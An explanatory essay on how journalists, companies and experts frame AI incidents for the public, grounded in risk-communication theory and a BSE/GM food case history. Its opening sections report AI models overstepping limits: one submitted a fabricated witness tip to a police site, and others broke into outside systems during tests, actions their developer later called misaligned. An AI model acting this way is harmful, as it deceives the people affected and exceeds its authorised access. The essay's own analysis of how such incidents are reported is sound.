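# How science communicators reassure or warn the public about AI incidents

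## Who explains AI incidents to the public, and what counts as reassuring or warning

Science communicators are the reporters, broadcasters, press officers, experts quoted by reporters, and independent video makers who explain science and technology to the public. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or does something its makers did not intend, nearly everyone outside the company depends on them to learn what happened and how much to worry. Some communicators calm their audience, while others alarm it. Researchers first studied the effects of both approaches in disputes over food, vaccines and industrial hazards, and AI incidents are now a new case.

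On July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It had seen nobody, and the page gave no description. The model's developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases "had minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said their own safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of what the system had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

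Both descriptions fit the facts. The tip went to spam, and no detective acted on it. An AI system also posed as a possible witness in a murder case. The police did not know this for 81 days, and Anthropic did not know it for the first 72.

An AI incident is an event, in use or in a test, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts against its makers' intentions. Some official definitions are narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the word only for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of rights. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The Philadelphia tip is hard to classify under the OECD's definitions, but it is an incident under the wider one because Anthropic listed it among things the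 model should not have done.

Reassurance lowers the audience's estimate of a danger or tells the audience that the danger is under control. Anthropic's statement did both, because the company also announced that it had cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. That condition might still worry a careful reader. A warning raises the audience's estimate of a danger or urges action against it. Either kind of message can be true. Communicators mostly reassure or warn by framing, which means stressing selected aspects of an event so that the audience gives them more weight. Anthropic listed the tip under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, put the anger of the police and the impersonation of a human being into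 the headline.

### From the company to the audience

Most of these stories start with the company, because it holds the logs. Anthropic's staff wrote the October account, sorted the behaviour into four categories and decided what to leave out. They did not name the organisations affected, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems and partly because the organisations had asked them not to. A company writes for customers and regulators as well as the public, which gives it reasons to sound calm, but it can still be frank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relayed Anthropic's admission that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". When a story starts with a leak, the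 leaker describes the incident first, and the company has to respond in the leaker's terms.

The Philadelphia case was unusual because the police gave their own account right away. An early CBS News story, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), relied on that account and described Anthropic's report as still planned. Reporters could therefore quote two sources with opposite interests.

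The first report of an AI incident often relies on one source, the company involved. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, repeated the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A reporter with a few hours and no access to the logs has little choice but to rely on the company's explanation, and one who covers the company every week also wants its staff to keep talking to them. But the reporter does control the opening line and the context. The Associated Press story on the Philadelphia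 tip, which ran as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), made the event seem more significant than Anthropic's account did by presenting it as the latest in a series of AI models acting in unintended ways.

The public also hears about AI incidents from experts quoted in the news. Reporters choose which experts to quote and which of the experts' comments to use. In Britain and Australia, a Science Media Centre, a type of office that grew out of earlier British science controversies, may collect expert comments on a breaking story and send them to journalists in bulk. An outside expert on AI usually has to judge an incident quickly from the company's description of it, and risks their reputation if they wrongly reassure or wrongly warn the public.

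Writers of follow-up explainers have more time and more freedom to use metaphor, but they compete for readers who have already seen the news. Android Authority, a consumer technology site, told its readers that the "reassuring thing" about sealed test environments is that models cannot do much damage outside them, and that the "less reassuring part" is that humans have to do the sealing. The article also carried a reader poll on what worried people most about AI agents on their phones, which drew 911 votes. Independent writers can publish right away. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who had no company or editor to satisfy, published his comment on the day of Anthropic's July disclosure. He gave readers both a warning and a reassurance, calling the run of incidents "something of a pattern" and Anthropic's cases less impressive than OpenAI's.

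In a broadcast interview, the producer picks the guest and the presenter picks the questions. The guest has a few minutes to answer and cannot revise what they have said. Broadcasters also reuse material. CBS News paired its online article about the Philadelphia tip with a video on a different matter, in which a security expert says that AI has driven a 90% jump in cyberattacks. People who came to the article to read about a spam-filtered web form would have seen a claim about a much more serious problem. Independent video makers write their own scripts, titles and thumbnails. Their income often depends on clicks and viewing time, and their reputation depends on whether subscribers continue to believe them.

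### Severity, agency and responsibility

"Reassuring" and "warning" describe a speaker's tone, which in comments on AI incidents mixes three separate claims. A severity claim is about how dangerous the incident was or what it signals about the future. An agency claim is about whether the AI had aims or a will of its own. A responsibility claim is about who is to blame: the model, the company, the victim or the regulator.

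A speaker can deny that a model has a will and still call an incident serious, just as an engineer can call a burst dam serious. Suppose that during a test, an AI agent, a system that takes many steps without supervision, gets into a real hospital's booking system and cancels forty appointments. The comments below about this incident are invented, but each represents a common type.

| Invented comment | Severity | Agency | Responsibility |
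|---|---|---|---|
| "There is nobody in there. A program got into a hospital because its makers left the door open, and that should frighten you." | Grave | Denied | Company |
| "It wanted to finish its task and it did not care who was in the way. The next one will be harder to stop." | Grave | Asserted | Model |
| "Someone left a setting on. Forty people have new appointments and the setting is off." | Slight | Denied | Company |
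| "It knew it was cheating. It is also a clumsy cheat, and the staff caught it within the hour." | Slight | Asserted | Model |
| "A teenager could have got in the same way. The hospital had not updated that server for three years." | Slight | Left open | Victim |
| "Patients came close to harm, and no law obliged anyone to tell them." | Grave | Left open | Regulator |

The first two comments are both warnings in tone, but the speakers disagree about what kind of thing the system is, and they would want different remedies. The first would make the company tighten its security, while the second doubts that tighter security would be enough.

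Claims also change type as news outlets repeat them. In the police statement as The Straits Times quoted it, "unacceptable" described the two-month delay, so it was a complaint about Anthropic's conduct. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* has the police calling the "rogue behavior" "unacceptable". This turns a responsibility claim into something close to an agency claim, while still presenting the word as a quotation. The July wire story that Fortune (2026) carried did something similar when it mentioned OpenAI's "rogue models" in passing.

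Denials of agency can be just as unclear. The Next Web wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out", but a few lines later it wrote that the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". Verbs like these are hard to avoid when describing what these systems do, and readers may remember them better than the denial.

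The distinction matters most when an explanation changes. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Anthropic first classed its summer break-ins as infrastructure and operational errors, not alignment failures, in which a model does not pursue what its makers intend. For a further analysis published in September, the company edited one test transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions. Anthropic now called the models' actions "misaligned", while stressing that they "remained within a narrow scope" and that no model had tried to hide evidence. This label moves part of the fault from the people who set up the test to the behaviour the model had learned, without implying that the model has a will. The company stayed reassuring about severity throughout, so anyone who scored only the tone of its statements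 could miss the change in its explanation.

### Why the people in between matter

Hardly anyone can check these accounts. Anthropic found its summer incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later searched 481 million transcripts that outsiders could not have searched. Even the target of an incident may be unable to see it. The Philadelphia police looked for the false tip in their records only after Anthropic told them it was there. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, note that media coverage especially sways public opinion on new technologies that ordinary citizens have little personal experience with. They also report a common criticism that companies assessing their own risks may concentrate on the ones that are easy to fix. Journalists are at least structurally independent of the companies, even when they repeat the companies'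 wording.

The law does little to give the public another source of information. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, reviewed the reporting duties in force or forthcoming as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents, and they don't require public disclosure either.

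Public incident databases are mostly compiled from news reports, so they provide little independent check on the news. Volunteers and editors add published reports to the AI Incident Database through a web form. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. It found that the number of reports per incident was a poor measure of public attention, because a single contributor had often collected them all. One contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

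The database's editors had also tried to collect official responses from the companies involved. Of the 163 reports they had tagged as responses, 97% did not meet the database's own definition, and only five were proactive statements by a developer or deployer. When a company's reaction did appear, it was often a quotation obtained by a journalist or regulator, so for many incidents the company's only recorded claim about responsibility was made because someone asked. The speaker often blamed a third party or the user. For example, after a hospital found that a sepsis-prediction program made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model themselves.

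The OECD's monitor relies on news even more directly. A commercial service groups the day's articles into events, and AI models decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or neither. If most of the articles about an event read like descriptions of a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its first label. When an event enters the monitor, another model writes the summary from three articles by highly ranked outlets. The system adds further articles for only about four days, so an entry can keep an early explanation after its author has revised it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated September 1, attributes the summer break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic published an analysis of its models' misaligned behaviour eight days later, and the summary doesn't mention it.

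Counts drawn from such sources need care because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw total combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. In their own trial, they searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two people, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. The 2025 figure was so high because a few entries condensed reports about large numbers of users.

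AI incident databases mostly lack the incidents that the news doesn't cover. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, argues that reporters favour novel and emotive stories about people, so technical incidents without a victim tend to go unreported. The 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) all came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. Slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Dramatic cases may make AI look more dangerous than it is, while the missing slow harms make it look safer.

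Several kinds of evidence bear on whether reassurance or warning serves the public better, but each is limited. Theories of risk communication make predictions that may be wrong. Histories of food and vaccine scares show how official reassurances and public warnings held up once the facts were known, but not whether a different spokesman would have changed the outcome. Counts of news coverage show what journalists publish, not what readers believe. Researchers can use records of past AI incidents to compare first explanations with later findings, at least for incidents that made the news. Controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, are the best way to show that wording changed an opinion, but they often measure the change within minutes and outside ordinary life. Polls can track a whole population's opinions through a real event, but other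 news during the same period may also affect those opinions.

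## What theories of risk communication predict

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. In the 1980s it almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the toxic waste sites on the federal clean-up list, yet millions of people who worried about toxic waste never tested their homes for radon. Sandman (1987), in *Risk Communication*, argued that experts and the public use the word "risk" differently, and he defined risk as "hazard" plus "outrage". Hazard is the expected number of deaths per year, which is what experts mean by risk. Outrage is everything else that makes a danger upsetting, which the public also counts.

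Sandman's *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) lists the main sources of outrage in pairs: coerced risks upset people more than voluntary ones, exotic more than familiar, catastrophic more than chronic, and unfair more than fair. People also react to who manages the danger and whether that person listens. In one of Sandman's examples, hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country, while hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both come to 50 expected deaths a year, but people will probably put up with A and certainly not with B. Sandman's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (1994) puts the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, so harm accounts for only about 4% of the variation in concern.

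The false murder tip in Philadelphia did almost no harm, but it had many of the features on the outrage list. Nobody had asked the police whether they wanted to take part in a test, the technology was unfamiliar, and someone else controlled it. Anthropic's reassurance addressed the hazard, but the police were angry about the delay. Sandman advises anyone trying to reassure people to first treat them honestly and respect their right to decide for themselves, and only then explain how small the hazard is. He thought the explanation does little good if it comes first.

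Sandman said warners should do the opposite and make serious hazards "more outrageous", as campaigners had done with drunk driving and second-hand smoke. AIHA's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a profile of Sandman from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, quotes him as saying that people are sometimes apathetic and that he then helps his client arouse more outrage. On this view, a communicator who wants the public to care about a slow harm, such as growing dependence on chatbots, should expect statistics alone to fail. His advice to both reassurers and warners assumes that somebody already knows which hazards are serious, but people are usually still arguing about that after a new AI incident.

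The word "outrage" can also mislead. Sandman insisted that the outrage factors "are not distortions" and belong to what people properly mean by risk. But an article on his formula published by AIHA (2024) calls his total "perceived risk" and the calculated figure "objective risk". Those labels wrongly imply that only the assessor relies on facts. For example, it is a fact that 81 days passed before the Philadelphia police heard of the false tip, and people can use it to guess how Anthropic will handle the next incident.

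The philosopher Wolff makes a related argument that the cause of a hazard matters in its own right, so a risk assessment that leaves it out cannot show by itself that people are being irrational. In the invented case of the AI agent that cancels forty hospital appointments, the harm today is the same whether a clerk mistyped a setting or the agent worked around a block, but people can infer much more about next year's risk from the second cause. An adviser who classifies the public's alarm as outrage may recommend an apology when the system needs repair. Sandman saw this danger himself and complained about managers who hoped that clever communication could replace managing the risk.

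### How a small accident becomes a large event

Sandman's formula describes how people react to a danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to describe how that reaction spreads through a society. They borrowed the idea of a signal from communications theory. In their account, information about an event passes through "amplification stations", which strengthen or weaken it before passing it on. These stations include the scientist who assesses the risk, the responsible agency, the news media, activist groups and friends.

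A station first filters the information, since nobody can attend to all of it. It then decodes what is left, draws inferences using mental shortcuts, attaches values, and checks the result against what peers think. People then form an intention to tolerate the risk or act against it, and some of them act. Those actions have effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, that other people react to in turn. Kasperson and colleagues compared the process to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

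Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the utility, brought stricter regulation and reduced the use of reactors worldwide. In a smaller case, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese and ordered it burned. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. An AI company that welcomes a competitor's incident may likewise lose business because of it.

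In their 1988 paper, Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring claims could effectively counter frightening ones, and cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. They argued that a large volume of coverage can raise concern whatever its accuracy or content. An expert who goes on television day after day to say that nothing much happened may therefore be prolonging the coverage. They also argued that public disputes between experts tend to increase uncertainty and reduce the credibility of official spokespeople.

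The most useful idea for AI incidents is signal value, meaning what an event seems to indicate about future harm. A train crash can kill many people yet cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause great concern if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand the technology or cannot control it. Communicators can therefore make a reasonable case for warning the public about an incident even when nobody was hurt. Signal value also explains why some reassurances fail. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that when regulators say a contaminant poses very low risks "as compared with other risks", the public may hear that the managers do not care who gets harmed. A company that compares an AI break-in with the far larger number of human break-ins should expect much the same response. The public's interpretation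 of an event may still be wrong, since people can see a pattern in unrelated accidents or miss a real one.

The same process can also weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation. Their examples included radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, describes a study of the American opioid crisis in which muted public reactions before 2011 allowed the problem to grow into a national emergency. Attention to one danger can also reduce attention to others. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 coverage had displaced news about other risks. A run of stories about AI hacking could plausibly displace stories about AI and loneliness.

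The 2022 review calls social amplification a framework and "not a theory", and reports critics' complaint that nobody can test it and that it only helps to describe events afterwards. Some evidence supports its predictions. For example, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* reports that the perceived risk of genetically modified food rose with media attention and seemed to fall as attention declined. But Bryce and colleagues note that researchers still lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has occurred.

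The deeper difficulty is that calling a signal "amplified" requires a baseline. Kasperson and colleagues denied in 1988 that there is any "true" risk which society then distorts. Yet they began by asking why risks that technical experts assess as minor cause such strong concern, which makes the experts' estimate the baseline. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to this, and Jerry Busby and colleagues later proposed dropping the baseline and studying how groups come to hold views of a risk that other groups contest. The objection is especially strong for AI, because experts judging what an incident portends have only a few years of evidence about systems that change every few months, whereas engineers have decades of operating records for reactors. A commentator who writes that the media "amplified" a break-in is making a claim about how serious it was, and ought to defend that claim.

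### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Whether a reassurance or a warning works depends partly on who the audience trusts. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 college students to rate how much each of 45 hypothetical news items about a local nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only good news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal power to shut the plant down.

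Slovic offered several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad events usually take a definite form, such as an accident or a lie, whereas safety mostly consists of nothing happening. People give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust a manager avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret later events with suspicion. He saw all this as a side effect of participatory democracy, made stronger by technological and social change, rather than a result of public ignorance.

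Later surveys also found the asymmetry but suggested it was less severe. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found it in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covered nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's initial trust in an industry mattered as well as the news. According to the 2022 review of social amplification, Angela Bearth and Michael Siegrist think the evidence does not justify talk of a "death spiral" of trust, and add that communicators do worse if they start out defensive.

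The theory predicts that a company playing down an AI incident will gain little trust by being right, because the audience sees only that nothing happened. One exposed falsehood may destroy more trust than years of accurate statements have built. Giving an outsider the power to stop a test should help more than another promise to be careful. People who warn the public start with an advantage because bad news sounds credible. However, the students in Slovic's study rated the managers of a hazardous plant, so his data don't show how much trust a journalist loses after a false alarm.

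### Warnings that leave people nothing to do

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model is a theory of fear appeals, which are messages that try to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat. Its central claim is that even a trusted warning can fail if the audience sees no way to act on it. Witte introduced the model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* and applied it to public hazards a few years later.

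According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people appraise a risk message in two steps. They first ask how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there, as most people did with radon. If it seems serious, they ask whether anything can be done, which depends on whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out themselves (self-efficacy).

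As long as efficacy outweighs the threat, people try to control the danger, and a more frightening message makes them try harder. Once the threat outweighs efficacy, a crossover Witte called the critical point, they start to control their fear instead. They deny the danger, avoid thinking about it, or decide that someone is manipulating them. For someone with moderate confidence in the remedy, a more frightening message therefore helps only up to the critical point.

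The model predicts that many viewers will go into denial if a video maker says of an AI break-in that "the next one will be harder to stop" and adds nothing more. Viewers should respond better if the video also names an effective step they can take, such as cutting off an AI agent's access to their email.

Communicators who try to reassure the public can also make the mistake of discussing the size of a threat when most people want to know what can be done about it. After Chernobyl, European authorities told their citizens that their own countries' reactors were safe. But in a poll Witte cites, taken near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. After an AI incident,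 "We have switched off the agent's access, and here is how to check your appointment" should work better than "this was a minor event".

One part of Witte's model fits AI badly. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear rather than danger. But residents can't make a reactor safe by taking private precautions, and protest may be the most practical way to control the danger. The same is true of most risks from AI companies' internal tests. Whether a protest is a sensible response or a defensive one depends on whether it works, which can't be determined from the model.

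Researchers have run enough experiments on fear appeals to check some of Witte's predictions. They usually report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) lists earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, with positive but mostly modest average effects between 0.08 and 0.52.

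*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of these meta-analyses, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Strong appeals that included a statement about efficacy outperformed weak appeals by 0.43 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the strong-appeal group ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. Witte would have expected efficacy to help, but she would also have expected frightening messages without it to backfire. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which they did.

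Bigsby and Albarracín looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective. Statements that people were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference, and neither did statements that the action was ineffective, even though these should have been the surest way to produce denial.

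Other results fit Witte's theory better. Bigsby and Albarracín report that Peters and colleagues, who looked only at behaviour, found an overall effect of 0.11 that could have been chance, but a significant effect of 0.31 when both kinds of efficacy were high. Those figures come from eight and six comparisons, so neither is very reliable. Sheeran and colleagues found an effect of 0.98 for messages and other interventions that actually raised both kinds of efficacy, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. Part of the disagreement may arise because Bigsby and Albarracín recorded whether a message contained encouraging words about people's abilities, and such words may not make people feel more capable.

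Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks they work only in very rare cases and another that thinks they generally work. Much depends on what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. On average, frightening messages seem to shift opinions somewhat and rarely backfire, but their effect on action is much less certain. Trials of messages about AI are a separate, newer body of work, and few AI incidents have a remedy as simple as a vaccine.

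### False alarms and missed warnings

None of these theories establishes how often a communicator should warn the public. That depends on how well the communicator can tell serious incidents from minor ones, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a hypothetical example, someone comments on 100 AI incident stories, 10 of which reveal a serious problem, but nobody knows at the time which 10.

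| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Calls that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicator warns | 8 | 18 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Communicator reassures | 2 | 72 | 72 of 74 (97%) |

The reassurances look far more reliable than the warnings, mostly because serious problems are rare. Only 10% of the stories involve one, so reassurances given at random would be right 90% of the time and warnings given at random would be right 10% of the time. The communicator's warnings are right 30% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance, while the reassurances are right 97% of the time, only seven percentage points better than chance.

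The communicator makes the right call 80 times out of 100. A colleague who reassures every time, without reading the stories, is right 90 times but misses every serious problem.

The score is misleading because it gives equal weight to false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose a false alarm does harm F and a missed serious problem does harm M. The communicator's mistakes then do 18F + 2M of harm, compared with 10M for someone who always reassures and 90F for someone who always warns. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 38F, 100F and 90F, so the communicator does the least harm. The communicator does less harm than the constant reassurer when M is more than 2.25 times F. Once M is more than 36 times F, warning about everything does the least harm.

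For a single story, the rule is to warn when the chance of a serious problem is greater than F/(F + M), where F is the harm done by a false alarm and M is the harm done by a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. A communicator who follows the rule can therefore expect many warnings to turn out to be false alarms.

The best policy also depends on how common serious problems are. Suppose only 10 stories in 1,000 are serious, and the communicator still catches 80% of the serious cases and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. The communicator will give 8 correct warnings and 198 false ones. A miss would have to be almost 25 times as bad as a false alarm before this communicator did better than one who always reassures. So two people who agree about a communicator's skill can still disagree about whether to listen, because one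 thinks serious incidents are common and the other thinks they are rare.

In practice, the harm done by each error varies. If each false alarm makes the audience a little less likely to listen, the eighteenth does more harm than the first, and some correct warnings will do no good. A missed case may do more harm if the public later learns that an expert had reassured them about it, as Slovic's asymmetry would suggest. The errors also affect different people, since a false alarm hurts a company's press officer straight away, while a missed problem may mostly hurt strangers.

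A communicator can avoid some of this by giving odds, although odds make a duller headline. If eight of the 26 suspicious stories turn out to be serious, saying of each that there is "roughly a one in three chance that this is serious" describes the group well.

The table also assumes that the truth eventually comes out in every case. Reporters and regulators may investigate after a warning, but they often don't after a reassurance. If nobody discovers the two serious problems that the communicator dismissed, the public record will show 74 reassurances and no mistakes.

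## Case history: mad cow disease and genetically modified food in Britain

British ministers spent much of the decade before 1996 telling the public that beef was safe to eat. On March 20 of that year, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that infected beef was the most likely source.

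In early 1999 a new government told the same public that genetically modified (GM) food was safe to eat. Later research has mostly supported that claim, but much of the press, the food trade and the public rejected it at the time. A popular explanation is that the earlier false reassurance about beef made people distrust the sounder one about GM food. There is decent evidence for this, though less than such a neat story might lead readers to expect.

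### "Beef is safe"

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, slowly destroys a cow's brain. Vets confirmed the first British cases in late 1986. The disease spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle. Sheep had long suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, with no sign that it infected people who ate them, and officials hoped BSE would not infect people either.

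The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a senior agriculture official who told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The public mostly heard the first part. Both parts were true, but a lack of evidence is reassuring only if somebody has looked in a way that would have found some. In the late 1980s, no test could reliably detect BSE in live cattle without symptoms, and anyone who had caught it from beef would take years to fall ill.

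In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could cross between species. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, handed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. The gesture showed that he believed beef was safe, but it could not show that he was right, because the disease takes years to cause symptoms.

In 2000 the BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, published its *Findings and Conclusions*, which cleared the government of lying. Ministers and officials had believed that the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, and most of them "emerge with credit" for their conduct before March 1996. But the inquiry also concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*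 quoted a harsher line from the report, that officials had followed "an approach whose object was sedation".

Officials misled the public without lying, partly by leaving out a condition. In 1989 the government had banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, so "beef is safe" meant safe as long as slaughterhouses removed those parts. The BSE Inquiry found that some official statements left this out and so seemed to mean that BSE could not infect people at all. The government did not hide the growing scientific doubts about the comparison with scrapie, but it never told the public that human infection had come to look more likely. The inquiry considered the impression that BSE could not infect people a significant reason the public felt betrayed when Dorrell made his announcement.

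The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous. Nobody had explained to the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that the disease might endanger humans, and the BSE Inquiry found that enforcement was less rigorous because so many people believed the disease was harmless to them. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule serves no purpose has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. Counting right and wrong predictions would not capture this harm, because the message affected the hazard itself.

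The people who raised the alarm were right that humans could catch BSE, but some suggested a far larger disaster than the one that followed. The microbiologist Richard Lacey said in 1990 that, if the worst fears came true, Britain could virtually lose a generation of people. Statisticians who modelled the epidemic in 1997 estimated that the eventual number of cases could be anywhere from about 75 to 80,000. When the inquiry finished in 2000, over 80 people had died or were thought to be dying. By 2016 the total in Britain was 178. The wide range accurately reflected how little anyone knew in 1997, and the total has so far stayed within it.

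### The potatoes and the newspapers

Genetic modification means inserting or altering genes directly, for example to make a crop survive a weedkiller. British shoppers were fairly calm about it at first. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office, describes how cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast arrived in the early 1990s and modified tomato paste in 1995–96. Both sold reasonably well, and neither attracted much hostile coverage.

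In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, went on the ITV programme World in Action to talk about rats that had eaten potatoes with an added snowdrop gene. He said the rats had stunted growth and weakened immune systems. According to Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999), he also warned that people who ate GM food were "unwitting guinea pigs in a mass experiment". He had not published the work. The institute suspended him and said he had become "muddled" about experiments that had not taken place.

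Six anonymous reviewers examined his data for the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999). They found that the modified potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones. To make up for this, the researchers had given the rats extra protein in the long feeding trial, and this supplement could have caused the differences. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people measuring the rats' organs knew which diet each rat had eaten. The researchers had also compared many outcomes in small groups of animals, which makes some chance differences likely, and had used the wrong statistical tests. The society advised that "no conclusions should be drawn" from the work.

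Pusztai did not accept this. He had already told MPs, in the *Memorandum submitted by Dr Arpad Pusztai* (1999), that the data supported his original suggestion of effects on the rats' organs, metabolism and immune function. The medical journal The Lancet later published a paper by Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen. edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research* reported that the Royal Society's president, Aaron Klug, called that paper flawed as well. The Lancet's editor, Richard Horton, defended his decision to publish but said it was "not a vindication of Pusztai's earlier claims", according to a news report reposted by IATP.

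The Royal Society avoided the mistake ministers had made over beef by writing that a lack of evidence of harm "does not mean that harmful effects can be categorically ruled out". It also pointed out that even a perfect experiment on one kind of potato could not settle whether GM foods in general were dangerous. That is as much a reason to doubt sweeping reassurances as to doubt Pusztai's claims.

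By then the public argument was about much more than Pusztai's rats. The media storm began in February 1999, six months after his broadcast of August 1998, when the Guardian published a letter from about 20 scientists supporting him. In the meantime the opposition had made GM food a party issue, and the Daily Mail and the Express, which were competing for readers, had taken up the cause. The Daily Mail formally launched its campaign on February 6, and the Independent on Sunday followed the next day. GM food led the news for more than a week. Political journalists wrote 45% of the news articles from February 11 and 12 whose writers Durant and Lindsey could classify, and science correspondents wrote none.

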